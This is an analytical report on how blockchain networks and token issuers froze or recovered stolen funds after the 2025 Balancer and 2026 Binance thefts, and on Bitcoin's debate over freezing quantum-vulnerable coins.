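Gnosis Chain is a smaller network that runs much the same software as Ethereum. On 3 November 2025, a thief exploited an error in Balancer, an exchange program that runs on several blockchains, and took about $128 million, including about $9.4 million on Gnosis Chain. The board in charge of Gnosis Chain's bridge, the service that moves tokens to and from other blockchains, temporarily stopped several major tokens from leaving the network. Validators also adopted a soft fork that blocked the thief's address.

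A freeze has to cover every way of moving the money. Sonic, another network affected by the Balancer theft, froze suspected addresses within two hours, but Elem and Talmon report that 78.5% of the funds there were lost anyway. The freeze blocked direct transfers from the thief's address but did not stop the thief from signing a permission that let a different, unfrozen address collect the tokens.

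The freeze on Gnosis Chain held, but it also kept the victims from their money. On 12 December Philippe Schommers, head of infrastructure at Gnosis, a company that helps to develop the network, announced a hard fork to recover it. He told The Defiant, in *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability*, that the fork would not alter the chain's history. This was true, but Ethereum's 2016 fork had not erased any blocks either, and people had objected to it because it took coins from an address without the holder's signature. Schommers argued more convincingly that validators already had this power and could use it openly to protect users while Gnosis worked towards a network in which nobody had it.

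Lefteris Karapetsas, founder of the software company Rotki, supported the fork and wrote that "choosing not to act is not neutrality". Several critics objected less to returning the money than to doing so without rules. Forum user TheVoidFreak wanted "a strict framework that no one can deviate from". Another, MichaelRealT, quoted by HODL FM, asked Gnosis to first define a process for all similar cases, so that it would not help only some victims. Luca Winter, whose company Serenita manages validators, also asked for ground rules.

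The complaint about unequal treatment had some basis. An older forum post, *Who can govern Gnosis Chain*, describes thefts that emptied two other services on the network, Agave and Hundred Finance. It discusses a hard fork to make the network's tokens safer, but not one to return the stolen money. The 2025 victims were luckier because validators had frozen the coins in time.

In a post quoted in Coinspeaker's *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty Post Balancer Hack Recovery Hard Fork*, the pseudonymous commentator Ignas asked whether the network would in future fork only for losses above 5% of the money deposited in its applications, and if so, why not 3%. The Balancer loss would have exceeded either threshold. DL News' *Gnosis Chain forks to recover $9m lost in Balancer hack* puts total deposits at $138 million, so the $9.4 million loss was almost 7% of them. As on Ethereum, the community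 acted when the loss was large relative to the network, although the sum was far smaller than the Bybit theft.

### Gnosis Chain: the hard fork

The fork took effect on 22 December, seven weeks after the theft. (Elem and Talmon put the gap at about 30 days.) The fork moved the coins to a wallet controlled by GnosisDAO, the organisation through which holders of the network's coin, GNO, vote on spending and strategy. The same Nethermind software release removed the freeze.

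Elem and Talmon call the fork "governance-approved", but DefiLlama's list of GnosisDAO votes shows none on it that December. According to Gnosis's documentation (2026), GnosisDAO does not directly control the network. The only vote was the validators' choice of software, and DL News reports that a majority installed the new version before the deadline.

Validators that refused the fork risked losing money. Those still running the old software rejected the fork's blocks, so they counted as absent on the majority's chain. Schommers had warned that such validators would be penalised, and the day after the fork Gnosis told the remaining operators to upgrade to avoid this. Coinspeaker reports that validators would first lose rewards and could, in extreme cases, lose part of their deposit. Gnosis did not say how many operators were affected. No lasting rival network like Ethereum Classic seems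 to have emerged from the split.

The penalties may have made the majority's support look stronger than it was. An operator who disliked the fork but expected it to succeed had good reason to install it to avoid the penalties. The Ethpool mining pool had similarly joined Ethereum's fork against its members' wishes.

It is also hard to tell how many independent operators made the choice. The Defiant's *Gnosis Chain to Abandon Its Validator Set and Settle to Ethereum* reports more than 100,000 validators in late 2022 and about 52,000 in July 2026. But each validator needs a deposit of only one GNO, about $115 at the time of the fork, and one operator can run thousands.

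### Did the voters have a real choice?

The main objection to freezing first is that the later vote only ratifies what a few people have already done. On Sui, a no vote would have blocked the upgrade, but nothing in the rules required validators to then lift the freeze. Voters were in effect choosing between returning the money to the victims and leaving it stuck, and few people would choose to leave it stuck. The 90.9% is therefore good evidence of support for returning the coins but weak evidence of support for the freeze. Ignas similarly thought that the soft fork on Gnosis Chain had already done the damage, whatever happened next.

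The reply is that a freeze, unlike a transfer, is reversible. Validators can resume processing an address's transactions, and its owner still has every coin. Once victims have received and spent the money from a transfer, nobody can retrieve it without taking coins from other people. It makes sense to let a few people take steps that others can undo, but to ask for much wider consent before irreversible ones.

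This is a good argument for a short freeze. But an owner who turns out to be innocent may have missed payments or been unable to sell as the coins lost value, and a freeze that nobody lifts has the same effect as confiscation. A better design would make the freeze lapse on a fixed date unless a vote renewed it. Voters would then decide on the freeze as well as the transfer.

The vote on Sui made some difference. Mysten Labs had withdrawn its code for skipping the signature check when it had no mandate, but a few days later validators accepted a similar exception that had been approved by a vote and was limited to two published transactions. However, critics warned in Crypto Valley Journal that a government could ask the Foundation to have someone's transactions blocked, and a later vote would not protect against this because the freeze alone would stop that person from spending.

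### What to do with the power afterwards

StakeWise responded to the Balancer theft in a different order. It accepts ether or GNO for staking and issues tradeable tokens, osETH and osGNO, in return. The thief had taken some of these tokens. DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds* describes how a seven-member emergency group acted on the night of the theft. The group controlled the wallet of StakeWise's DAO, which owned the tokens' programs. It gave that wallet the power to create and destroy tokens, destroyed those the thief held, created the same number for the DAO and then removed the power. The group recovered about $20.7 million.

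The group had transferred the tokens without a freeze or a vote beforehand. But the DAO still held them when its members voted in December on how to distribute them to the victims.

StakeWise also proposed giving up the power, saying that 3 November was the first time the group had used its emergency powers and should be "the last such time". StakeWise's *Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* argues that an attacker who deceived or hacked the group could use the same method to take anyone's tokens. Under the proposal, the group could still block malicious DAO transactions but could no longer propose its own. StakeWise would also lose the ability to let new programs create or destroy the tokens, so for osGNO it suggested waiting until a planned product was running on Gnosis Chain.

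The vote ran from 5 to 12 December, and DefiLlama's *StakeWise* records 5.76 million votes in favour and none against. Almost every StakeWise vote on the list ended with 100% in favour, so unanimity is normal. The decision is unusual, and it means that StakeWise could not get the tokens back this way after a similar theft of osETH.

By contrast, Stellar, a payments network, was due to vote in May 2026 on a proposal to make freezes a standard command in its protocol (Stellar, 2026). Its validators had already blocked access to parts of the ledger in two emergencies, after a software fault in October 2025 and a theft in February 2026. Under the proposal, users would be able to see the power and how it works, but validators could also use it in any later emergency.

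Gnosis had promised to draft rules for future thefts, but none of the votes DefiLlama lists up to August 2026 appears to be about them. That month GnosisDAO voted for a larger change, under which the network will retire its validators and rely on Ethereum for security. At first, Gnosis's own company will choose and order the transactions. The Defiant reports that the company will not be able to forge balances or reverse settled transactions, but it could delay or exclude payments. This initial arrangement falls short of the network Schommers had hoped for, in which nobody could block a transaction.

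## The Binance theft of October 2026: one crisis, many networks

The Balancer theft of 2025 hit several blockchains, and how much the victims recovered depended partly on who could stop the stolen coins from moving on each one. A far larger theft a year later allows a fuller comparison. On the evening of 29 October 2026, a thief robbed Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on ten blockchains at once and took most of the money within about 20 minutes. The victim and the thief were the same on all ten, but the people with the power to intervene differed from coin to coin.

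TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen coins, blames the theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit, in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026). Chainalysis, another tracing company, also thinks the unit was probably responsible, according to the Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). The FBI blamed the same unit for the earlier Bybit theft. North Korea denies any involvement, and Binance has not named a culprit.

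### What the thief took and what others stopped

Estimates of the total range from Binance's $6.3 billion to the $6.43 billion that Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) attributes to Elliptic, another tracing company. They probably differ mostly because coin prices changed. According to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026), TRM valued the coins at $6.36 billion when they moved and $6.23 billion when it reported, a gap of $130 million, which is as wide as the one between Binance and Elliptic. TRM's $6.36 billion is the most useful figure because TRM says when it valued the coins.

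By 00:30 UTC, TRM had counted about $2.7 billion as frozen, or 42% of the total. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) relays TRM's list of who had acted, and the first four on it are companies that issue tokens worth about a dollar each.

| Time (UTC) | Who decided | What they froze or moved |
|---|---|---|
| 21:01 | Tether | 971.1 million USDT, and about 1.77 billion in all by 00:30 |
| 21:04 | Circle | 823 million USDC, and 1.56 million later |
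| 22:01 | Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD |
| 22:10 | World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1 |
| 00:08 | Arbitrum's security council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, about $30 million |

Tether and Circle account for about 96% of the frozen money. Arbitrum's council, the only body on the list that governs a network, accounts for about 1%.

Almost all the money that was frozen or recovered was secured in the first few hours. On 1 December, Binance's barrister told a court that the total was about $2.86 billion, only slightly more than TRM had counted on the first night. Binance's 30 October figure of roughly $3 billion now looks a little high. The thief still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. The remaining $1.26 billion or so was in other coins.

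### Coins with an issuer

A dollar token is a program that keeps a list of balances. Its issuer can add an address to a second list, of blocked holders, and the program then stops moving that holder's tokens. The blockchain underneath keeps running as usual, so no node has to change its software and nobody has to vote. The issuer is a chokepoint, meaning a service or supplier that many users depend on and that can therefore refuse or restrict them.

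Tether froze the tokens in the thief's main wallet 37 minutes after the largest transfers, and Circle followed three minutes later. This is close to the 30-minute median that Elem and Talmon found for interventions by a few keyholders.

Ripple's position shows how much depended on an issuer's power over each coin. Ripple issues RLUSD and is also the company most closely associated with XRP, the coin of the XRP Ledger network. It could block the stolen RLUSD but not the stolen XRP. The thief took 233.46 million XRP, worth about $296 million, in the first four minutes, and as of 31 October all of it was still in one of the thief's addresses.

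The thief knew which coins others could freeze and sold them at a loss. According to TRM, the thief sold about 325 million USDT for about 122,300 ether, or roughly $2,650 per ether, when the market price was between $2,300 and $2,350. The thief lost around $40 million on the sale. The threat of a freeze therefore reduced the thief's proceeds even from coins that were not frozen, although the difference went to traders rather than Binance.

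After the Bybit theft, by contrast, exchanges and issuers froze only about 3% of the money in the first weeks. Novaknown attributes the improvement to the kinds of coin stolen, since Bybit had lost almost nothing but ether, whereas Binance held a lot of dollar tokens. This seems right, and it makes the 42% a poor forecast for the next theft, because a thief who expects a freeze within 40 minutes has good reason to take the ether first or sell the dollar tokens sooner.

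### Bitcoin and the Abu Dhabi court

No company or council could freeze the bitcoin or the ether. Ethereum's users could in principle have made another exception like the one in 2016. But the thief held 420,000 ether, a smaller share of the supply than was lost in the Bybit theft, and could move it at any moment, so the reasons for refusing a rollback in 2025 applied again.

Binance turned to the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own legal system. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports a November order covering assets worth up to $6.5 billion. According to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026), the court also told eighteen firms, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep the stolen tokens frozen. The freeze had been voluntary for these firms, and the order made it a legal duty.

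At a hearing on 1 December, Judge William Stone approved a six-week deadline for handing over stolen assets. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) reports that Binance is seeking handover orders against eleven defendants and has reached, or is close to reaching, agreements with five others. Binance must hold whatever it receives separately from its own money until the court decides who owns it. The judge also let Binance go to court in Singapore, where one company had declined to cooperate without a local order.

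The court's reach over bitcoin is weaker. Binance notified tens of thousands of wallets by sending them transactions carrying a legal notice in English, Korean and Chinese. *Binance’s Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the targeted wallets held about 21,543 bitcoin, 85% of it in 19 wallets. The notices cannot stop the holder from spending the bitcoin. They may still make it harder to sell, because an exchange that later accepts coins from those wallets can hardly claim it did not know about the dispute.

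### Arbitrum's security council

Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum and processes transactions more cheaply. It relies on programs on Ethereum to hold deposits and pass on instructions. One of these, the Inbox, lets people send transactions to Arbitrum through Ethereum, and Arbitrum's nodes rely on it to identify the sender.

A security council is a small named group with limited emergency powers over a network. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) describes how Arbitrum's council used its powers to temporarily replace the Inbox with a version that could send transactions from the thief's address without the thief's signature. The council moved the coins to a holding address and then restored the old version. It did this just over four hours after the theft began, slower than the median of 60 to 90 minutes that Elem and Talmon give for councils.

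People who ran Arbitrum nodes did not have to do anything, because their nodes already accepted whatever the Inbox passed on. An operator who objected could only leave. On Ethereum in 2016 and on Sui in 2025, the coins moved only after operators installed new software, which gave them at least a formal chance to refuse.

Under Arbitrum's constitution, as adopted in 2023, holders of the ARB token elect the council's twelve members. If nine members approve, the council may act without delay, but only in a security emergency, such as a critical flaw that threatens the network. The council must publish an explanation afterwards, and token holders can vote to reduce or abolish its powers.

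The Binance theft did not fit this mandate well. Nothing was wrong with Arbitrum, and it would have gone on working if the thief had kept the coins. Supporters can reply that the constitution mentions a flaw in the network only as an example. They can also point out that each ARB carries a vote, and that the thief's 74.6 million ARB were almost half of the 150 million needed for a quorum on a change to Arbitrum's constitution. The thief was in a hurry to sell and probably had no interest in voting, but leaving a thief with so many votes was a risk to the network itself.

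### The precedent of April 2026

The council had done something similar in April 2026, when it froze 30,765.67 ether, worth about $70 million, after a theft involving rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. In a forum thread called *[Constitutional] AIP*, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026) asked token holders to release the ether to compensate people who held rsETH. They called the release a "one-time measure".

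Gerstein, a lawyer, then claimed the ether for plaintiffs with unpaid American court judgments against North Korea. He served a restraining notice on Arbitrum's token holders in the same thread. His clients' claim presumably rests on the idea that whatever North Korea's hackers steal becomes North Korean property, which creditors can seize. The rsETH holders would answer that thieves don't own what they steal.

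Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* reports that the token holders approved the release in a preliminary vote despite the restraining notice. The court then allowed a binding vote, on the condition that the ether went to a wallet controlled by the company Aave LLC. The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, told voters that the notice would still apply to the ether there, and Aave Labs and colleagues rewrote their proposal to match.

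Opponents of Ethereum's 2016 fork had expected such demands to come from governments, but on Arbitrum private creditors made the demand through a court. The council's intervention had put the money where a known group of people could release it, so the creditors could direct their demand to that group.

### The vote on paying Binance

On 5 November, Binance asked Arbitrum's token holders for the coins the council had moved. According to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), the proposal goes through a week of discussion, a week of preliminary voting, two weeks of binding voting and a wait of about 18 days before it takes effect. If it passes, the Inbox will again get a temporary function, this time to send the coins to an address Binance has named.

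The quorum is half of the ARB holders have delegated for voting, but never less than 150 million or more than 450 million. By 2 December, voters had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December, so Binance cannot receive the coins before about 22 December. The long wait gives users who dislike a decision time to withdraw their money from Arbitrum before it takes effect.

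The votes in favour come to about 1.6% of the roughly 10 billion ARB created at launch. That is less than the 5.5% turnout in Ethereum's 2016 coin vote, which only set a default. Arbitrum's vote is binding, and its software will carry out the result without the approval of anyone who runs a node.

The voters also face some legal pressure. On 1 December, during the vote, Binance told the Abu Dhabi court that it had reached an agreement in principle with the Arbitrum Foundation. The Foundation cannot move the coins itself, so the agreement depends on the vote. As on Sui, a vote against the transfer would only leave the coins where they are.

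Three Binance companies have also offered to compensate the Foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, the company that built Arbitrum, for any legal claims against them, without an upper limit. If a court forbids the transfer, Binance will suspend it. After what happened in April, those covered by the offer have good reason to want this protection. The Ethereum editor Yoichi Hirai had already resigned over legal risk in 2018.

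### The proposal on Polygon

A separate proposal on Polygon, another network that runs Ethereum-style programs, would use a hard fork to recover $6.8 million. It lists Binance and Polymarket, a betting market on Polygon, as its proponents.

Polygon's operators would have a choice that Arbitrum's did not, because each of them would have to install the new software. But the sum is only about 0.1% of what the thief took from Binance. Ethereum in 2016 and Gnosis Chain in 2025 made exceptions for losses that were large relative to the network. By that standard the case for a fork is weak, since Polygon is far larger than Gnosis Chain. The proposal does at least identify who is requesting the fork, however, and a fork that nobody opposes takes little work, so the operators may decide that returning the money is worth the effort.

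### THORChain

THORChain is a network for exchanging coins between blockchains. A user can send in ether and receive bitcoin from vaults that the network's node operators control jointly. No company handles the order, but the operators can vote to halt trading in a coin. In January 2025, they suspended THORChain's lending and savings services because the network could not pay what it owed.

Bybit's thieves began using THORChain the following month to turn ether into bitcoin. The FBI asked exchanges and node operators to block the thieves' addresses. THORChain's operators halted ether trading three times but eventually voted 19 to 18 to reopen it. The other 53 of the 90 operators recorded no position. A leading developer known as Pluto left the project after operators overturned a halt.

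One operator changing sides would have reversed the result. A majority of all 90 operators would have been 46, and neither side had half that many votes. If resuming trade in ether had required 46 votes, it would have stayed closed, and if halting it had required 46, it would never have closed. The vote therefore shows very little about what the operators as a group wanted. Many of those who did not vote may have preferred not to leave a record, since a vote to reopen could draw prosecutors' attention and a vote to halt could anger users.

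After the Binance theft, the question of whether to halt THORChain came up again, and one of its co-founders opposed a halt. By early November, the thief had used THORChain to swap about 80% of the stolen SOL, the Solana network's coin, for bitcoin, according to a headline from 品傳媒. The thief had taken 970,500 SOL, so the swapped share would be about 776,000 SOL, worth around $70 million at the time. That is more than twice what Arbitrum's council had recovered.

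The case against halting is partly practical. A halt stops all customers from trading that coin, while the thief can look for another exchange. Blocking only the thief's addresses is a narrower remedy, but it fails as soon as the thief opens new ones. Defenders of THORChain also fear that if operators begin to judge where coins came from, any government can give them a list of people to refuse.

The thief gave up more than a tenth of the value of 325 million USDT to convert it quickly, which weakens this last point. It suggests that large, fast conversions are expensive and that closing a big exchange route would hurt the thief. The appeal to neutrality also has a problem, because THORChain's operators had already stopped some services to deal with the network's own debts, and they earn fees from the swaps they decline to stop. They cannot claim to lack the power to halt, though they can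 defend a policy of using it only when the system itself is in danger.

### Does the help go only to the powerful?

Critics say that networks that call themselves neutral make exceptions for the powerful. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, also sees the council's action as a sign of how much control a few people still have over the network.

Binance had resources that few victims have. It had barristers in Abu Dhabi within weeks, and it could offer Arbitrum's council an unlimited indemnity. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, had pleaded guilty in 2023 to a felony linked to the exchange's failure to prevent money laundering, and later received a presidential pardon. Someone who loses $50,000 to the same hackers has little chance of persuading nine council members to rewrite the Inbox that night.

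But Binance, the world's largest exchange, could do nothing about the stolen bitcoin and ether despite its wealth. The April intervention on Arbitrum was meant to help ordinary holders of rsETH, although large companies argued for it on their behalf. It is also reasonable to save emergency powers for large losses, because each use reduces trust in the network somewhat, whether it recovers $50,000 or $50 million. The problem is that Arbitrum has no published threshold that a smaller victim could cite.

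The thief's identity strengthens the case for acting. TRM puts North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts since 2017 at $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026, most of it from Binance. Experts told the Associated Press that such money supports the country's economy and its nuclear programme. If that is right, people who have never used Binance also benefit when somebody stops the stolen coins from moving. But the council had to act on the night of the theft, when the attribution to North Korea came from private companies and no court had examined it.

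This argument supports stopping the coins much more strongly than returning them, because North Korea cannot spend the ether in Arbitrum's holding address whether or not Binance gets it back. The case for returning the coins has to rest on the ordinary claim that they belonged to Binance. That claim looks sound, and Binance says it has covered its customers' losses out of its own money and a reserve fund. But Binance's claim is no stronger than that of any other victim whose coins can be traced. If Arbitrum's voters accept it, they will have trouble explaining why a small company with equally good evidence should get less.

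## Bitcoin and quantum computers: whether to freeze coins before an attack

After the Binance theft, issuers froze the stolen dollar tokens, but nobody could freeze the stolen bitcoin. Bitcoin's users are now arguing over whether to freeze vulnerable coins before anyone steals them. They fear that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, will one day forge the signatures that protect old coins. A forged signature would pass the same checks as a real one, so any rule that stops a thief from spending the coins would also stop their owner. The rule must take effect before the thefts begin, because Bitcoin has no practical way to take coins back afterwards.

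### Which coins are exposed

A Bitcoin holder has a private key, which is a secret number, and a public key calculated from it using elliptic curves. The holder signs payments with the private key, and nodes check the signatures against the public key. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer work out the private key from the public key in any realistic time. A large enough quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. By recent estimates, it would need about 1,200 error-corrected qubits, the units in which a quantum computer stores information.

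The attacker has to see the public key first. Bitcoin's earliest addresses display it on the ledger. Most later ones display only a hash of the key, a fingerprint that even a quantum computer could not easily reverse. Spending from such an address reveals the key, so the coins in it are exposed if the owner keeps using it. Coins whose key is still hidden by a hash are at risk only for the minutes between sending a payment and its confirmation.

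Estimates of how many coins are exposed to quantum attack vary. *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal*, an early version of a plan to freeze old coins, puts the share at roughly 25% of all bitcoin. A Human Rights Foundation report, read aloud in Bitcoin Audible's *The Quantum Threat to Bitcoin*, lists 1.72 million vulnerable coins, possibly dormant or lost, in very early address types, and 4.49 million other vulnerable coins. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026) cites a count of about 6.9 million, or 34% of the roughly 20 million coins in existence.

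About 1.1 million of the exposed coins are linked to Nakamoto. Bitcoin's miners would need nearly seven years at the present rate to produce that many. Nakamoto received them in about 22,000 block rewards of 50 coins each, and an attacker would have to crack the rewards' keys one at a time.

A coin that has not moved for 15 years is not necessarily lost. EconoTimes reports that on 3 December 2026, someone moved 1,350 coins out of exposed addresses, and that miners had earned those coins before 2011. Nobody can tell from the ledger which of the other old coins have a living owner who still has the key.

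### New addresses and signatures

The least disputed proposals would give owners somewhere safe to move their coins. BIP-360 would create a type of address that keeps public keys off the ledger until the owner spends. This protects coins until they are spent, but owners would have to keep their public keys secret, and wallets now routinely share them with other software and services. Wuille (2026) calls these restrictions "extremely onerous" in *Giving teeth to expected EC disabling*.

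Full protection also needs a signature that a quantum computer can't forge. One candidate, SHRINCS, relies only on hashes. Its signatures are a few hundred bytes at best, compared with about 64 today, so fewer payments would fit in a block and the old dispute over block size could return. To keep its signatures small, a wallet must record which one-time keys it has used, because using one twice can help a forger. According to CoinLab's *SHRINCS researchers publish draft post-quantum security analysis* (2026), the scheme's designers want more independent review and say it is not ready for use.

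Bitcoin could adopt both changes by soft fork, and nobody would have to use them. Neither would protect an owner who never moves their coins.

### A deadline for old signatures

BIP-361 would freeze coins that their owners have not moved to the new kind of address. Under the draft CoinDesk described in July 2025, users could no longer send coins to the old kinds of address three years after BIP-360 takes effect. Two years later, nodes would reject all signatures of the old type. The freeze would therefore also cover unmoved coins whose public keys have never been made public.

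An optional last phase would let some late owners recover their coins. Many wallets calculate their private keys from a seed phrase, a list of words the owner writes down. A quantum computer could work out the private key but not the words, so owners could prove the coins are theirs by proving they know the words, without revealing them. Wallets began using these phrases in 2013, too late for Nakamoto's coins, so the recovery phase would exclude some of the owners most likely to miss the deadline.

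### A tripwire

Wuille's proposal would automatically disable the old signatures for the new addresses once there was proof that someone could forge them. The new software would include a public key that developers had generated so that nobody knows its private key. A valid signature for that key would therefore show that someone had broken the cryptography. If one appeared in a block, then from the next block on, coins in the new addresses could move only with post-quantum signatures. Wuille credits the idea to Tadge Dryja, another developer.

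The tripwire would affect only coins in the new addresses. It is meant to settle in advance whether switching off old signatures there would be confiscation. Anyone with a powerful enough quantum computer could trigger it at any time, so everyone who moves coins to the new addresses must be ready to use the new signatures. Wuille thinks users who have accepted this could not complain if a later soft fork switched off the old signatures before anyone triggered the tripwire.

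### Making theft a losing bet

Cory Fields, another Bitcoin developer, published a more unusual idea on 4 November 2026, which he called a thought experiment and not a formal proposal. 蕃新聞's *比特幣開發者提「量子地雷」構想 讓量子竊賊賠上等額抵押品* (2026) reports that, once quantum theft became possible, anyone spending an old coin would have to add an equal amount of their own money, and the whole sum would be locked for about 30 days. During that time, an owner who had already planted a hidden proof of ownership, which Fields calls a "landmine", could use it to take back the coin and keep the thief's deposit.

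Suppose a thief attacks a coin worth *v* and thinks the chance that it has a landmine is *m*. The thief gains *v* if there is no landmine and loses *v* if there is one, so the expected gain is (1 − *m*)*v* − *mv* = (1 − 2*m*)*v*. The thief expects to lose money only if *m* is above one half. Thieves can't see the landmines, so owners who plant them also protect some who do not. But a thief would look for coins whose owners are probably dead, and for those *m* is close to zero.

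Fields therefore suggests auctions for unmined coins. In one version, the highest bidder gets the coins minus their bid, and the second-highest bidder loses their bid. This would reduce the thief's profit without returning anything to the owner or their heirs.

| Proposal | If the owner is dead or absent | If the owner acts late |
|---|---|---|
| New addresses only | A thief can take exposed coins. Coins behind a hash stay put. | The owner keeps exposed coins only by moving them before a thief does. |
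| BIP-361 | The coins are frozen, unless heirs have a seed phrase and the recovery phase exists. | After the deadline, the owner needs a seed phrase and the recovery phase. |
| Tripwire | Old addresses get no protection. In new ones, heirs need the post-quantum key. | A user of the new addresses without a working post-quantum key loses access. |
| Landmines and auctions | A thief or a bidder gets exposed coins, unless heirs use a landmine in time. | The owner must find matching money and may lose the coins to a faster thief. |

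### The case for a freeze

Chaincode Labs, a Bitcoin research group, calls the choice "burn vs. steal". Jameson Lopp, an engineer who co-wrote BIP-361, prefers burning. In *Against Allowing Quantum Recovery of Bitcoin* (2025), he wrote that the danger was "far from a crisis" but that he wanted to start the discussion because Bitcoin is so hard to change. Supporters of a freeze argue that doing nothing also decides who gets the coins, because whoever first builds a powerful enough quantum computer can take them. Nakamoto once wrote that lost coins make everyone else's worth slightly more, and by the same logic, a thief who puts them back into circulation lowers the value of everyone else's.

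Some developers would let the market decide, leaving old coins to whoever can crack them. Cruz (2025) replied on the mailing list that this sounds fair at first but could turn into a mess. BIP-361 adds that the thief may not want money, since a hostile government might use the coins to destroy trust in Bitcoin. In *Quantum Attack Game Theory*, Lopp criticises the common assumption that an attacker would sell the coins and leave, and that the price would then recover. Even if Bitcoin were not the first target, BIP-361 says in a passage quoted by Bitcoin Magazine, knowledge that such a quantum computer exists "will damage faith in the network".

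### The case against it

Opponents of a freeze argue that Bitcoin is valuable because nobody can take or disable another person's coins. Cory Klippsten, who runs the bitcoin company Swan, called freezing "coin confiscation". Tether and the investment firm Strive also reject freezing Nakamoto's coins.

Rob Hamilton, the chief executive of AnchorWatch, favours "letting the coin sit", according to EconoTimes' *AnchorWatch CEO Opposes Freezing Satoshi-Linked Bitcoin During Quantum Upgrade Debate* (2026). He wants people to judge the morality and legality of a rule change separately from how Nakamoto's coins might affect the price in the short term. This point is strong because the people who would decide on a freeze hold coins that would be worth more if others' coins disappeared. Dead and absent owners could not object, and most of the people deciding would have moved their own coins to safety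 by the deadline.

Michael Saylor, the executive chairman of Strategy, which holds a very large amount of bitcoin, supports work on new signatures but endorses "no BIP, soft fork, hard fork, or coin freeze" (Prior, 2026, *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures*). He would accept a mandatory change only after reproducible, independently verified proof that someone can forge old signatures in practice. He earlier suggested phasing those signatures out and permanently keeping unmoved coins out of circulation.

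A freeze could stop a powerful quantum computer from claiming Nakamoto's coins, because nodes enforcing it would reject every signature of the old type, however it was produced. Charles Hoskinson, a former Ethereum executive who founded the rival network Cardano, says no policy could do this, but he is wrong if the freeze holds. It would hold only on networks whose users enforced it, and opponents could keep a version of Bitcoin without it.

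Opponents of a freeze want Bitcoin to keep its promise that nobody will disable an owner's coins and that nobody without the key can spend them. If the cryptography fails, Bitcoin cannot keep both parts of that promise for exposed coins whose owners do not move them. For a dead owner without heirs, a freeze and theft are equally bad. For a living owner who misses the warnings, a freeze is better than theft only if it includes a recovery phase, so that phase is more important than its "optional" label suggests. If a quantum computer capable of the attack never arrives, a freeze would be worse than doing nothing, and Saylor's demand for proof is meant to prevent that.

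### The pledge of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, nine developers promised to make post-quantum signatures their top priority. *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields and colleagues, 2026) lists them as Wuille, Fields, Murch, Matt Corallo, Tim Ruffing, Antoine Poinsot, Michael Ford, Jonas Nick and Greg Sanders. They "sign as individuals and do not speak for any organizations or projects", although some reports described them as firms. By the end of January 2027, they intend to draft proposals for a signature scheme, its integration into Bitcoin's payment rules and at least one new address type. They set no deadline for old coins, and wrote that adoption would depend on Bitcoin's users.

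The immediate cause was an announcement about AI, not a quantum computer. The day before, American security agencies had said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, though the National Security Agency also spoke of a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, 2026, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not say which cryptography was affected, but said that the new post-quantum standards were not (Alspach, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*).

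The nine developers cited the agencies' announcement and said they had no inside information and knew of no concrete attack. CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026) reports that Bitcoin holders sold at a combined loss of about $4 billion on 3 December.

A mathematical shortcut that ran on ordinary computers would expose the same coins as a quantum computer, possibly with less warning. In October, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, had already urged large holders to prepare for "bunker mode" because of a threat unrelated to quantum computers. Daodu (2026) says in *Can Quantum Computers Break Bitcoin?* that this threat could arrive within months.

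### A deadline nobody knows

Bitcoin's users don't know how long they have before a quantum attack becomes possible, whereas the DAO's investors knew in 2016 roughly how long they had before the thief could withdraw the ether. *Bitcoin developers are sleepwalking towards collapse*, an essay by an investor in quantum security, reports that several manufacturers expect a large, working quantum computer between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one around 2033. These dates depend on hardware progress, so they give little guidance on when someone might find a mathematical shortcut.

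Uncertainty about whether an attack will come makes agreement harder even among people who want the same thing. Suppose a freeze would cost holders 5% of the value of their coins by weakening trust in Bitcoin's rules, and an attack without a freeze would cost them 30%. A freeze is then worth it only if the chance of an attack is above 5/30, or about 17%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should oppose the freeze and someone who puts it at 25% should support it, even if they agree on everything else. Probably nothing short of an attack would show which of them is right.

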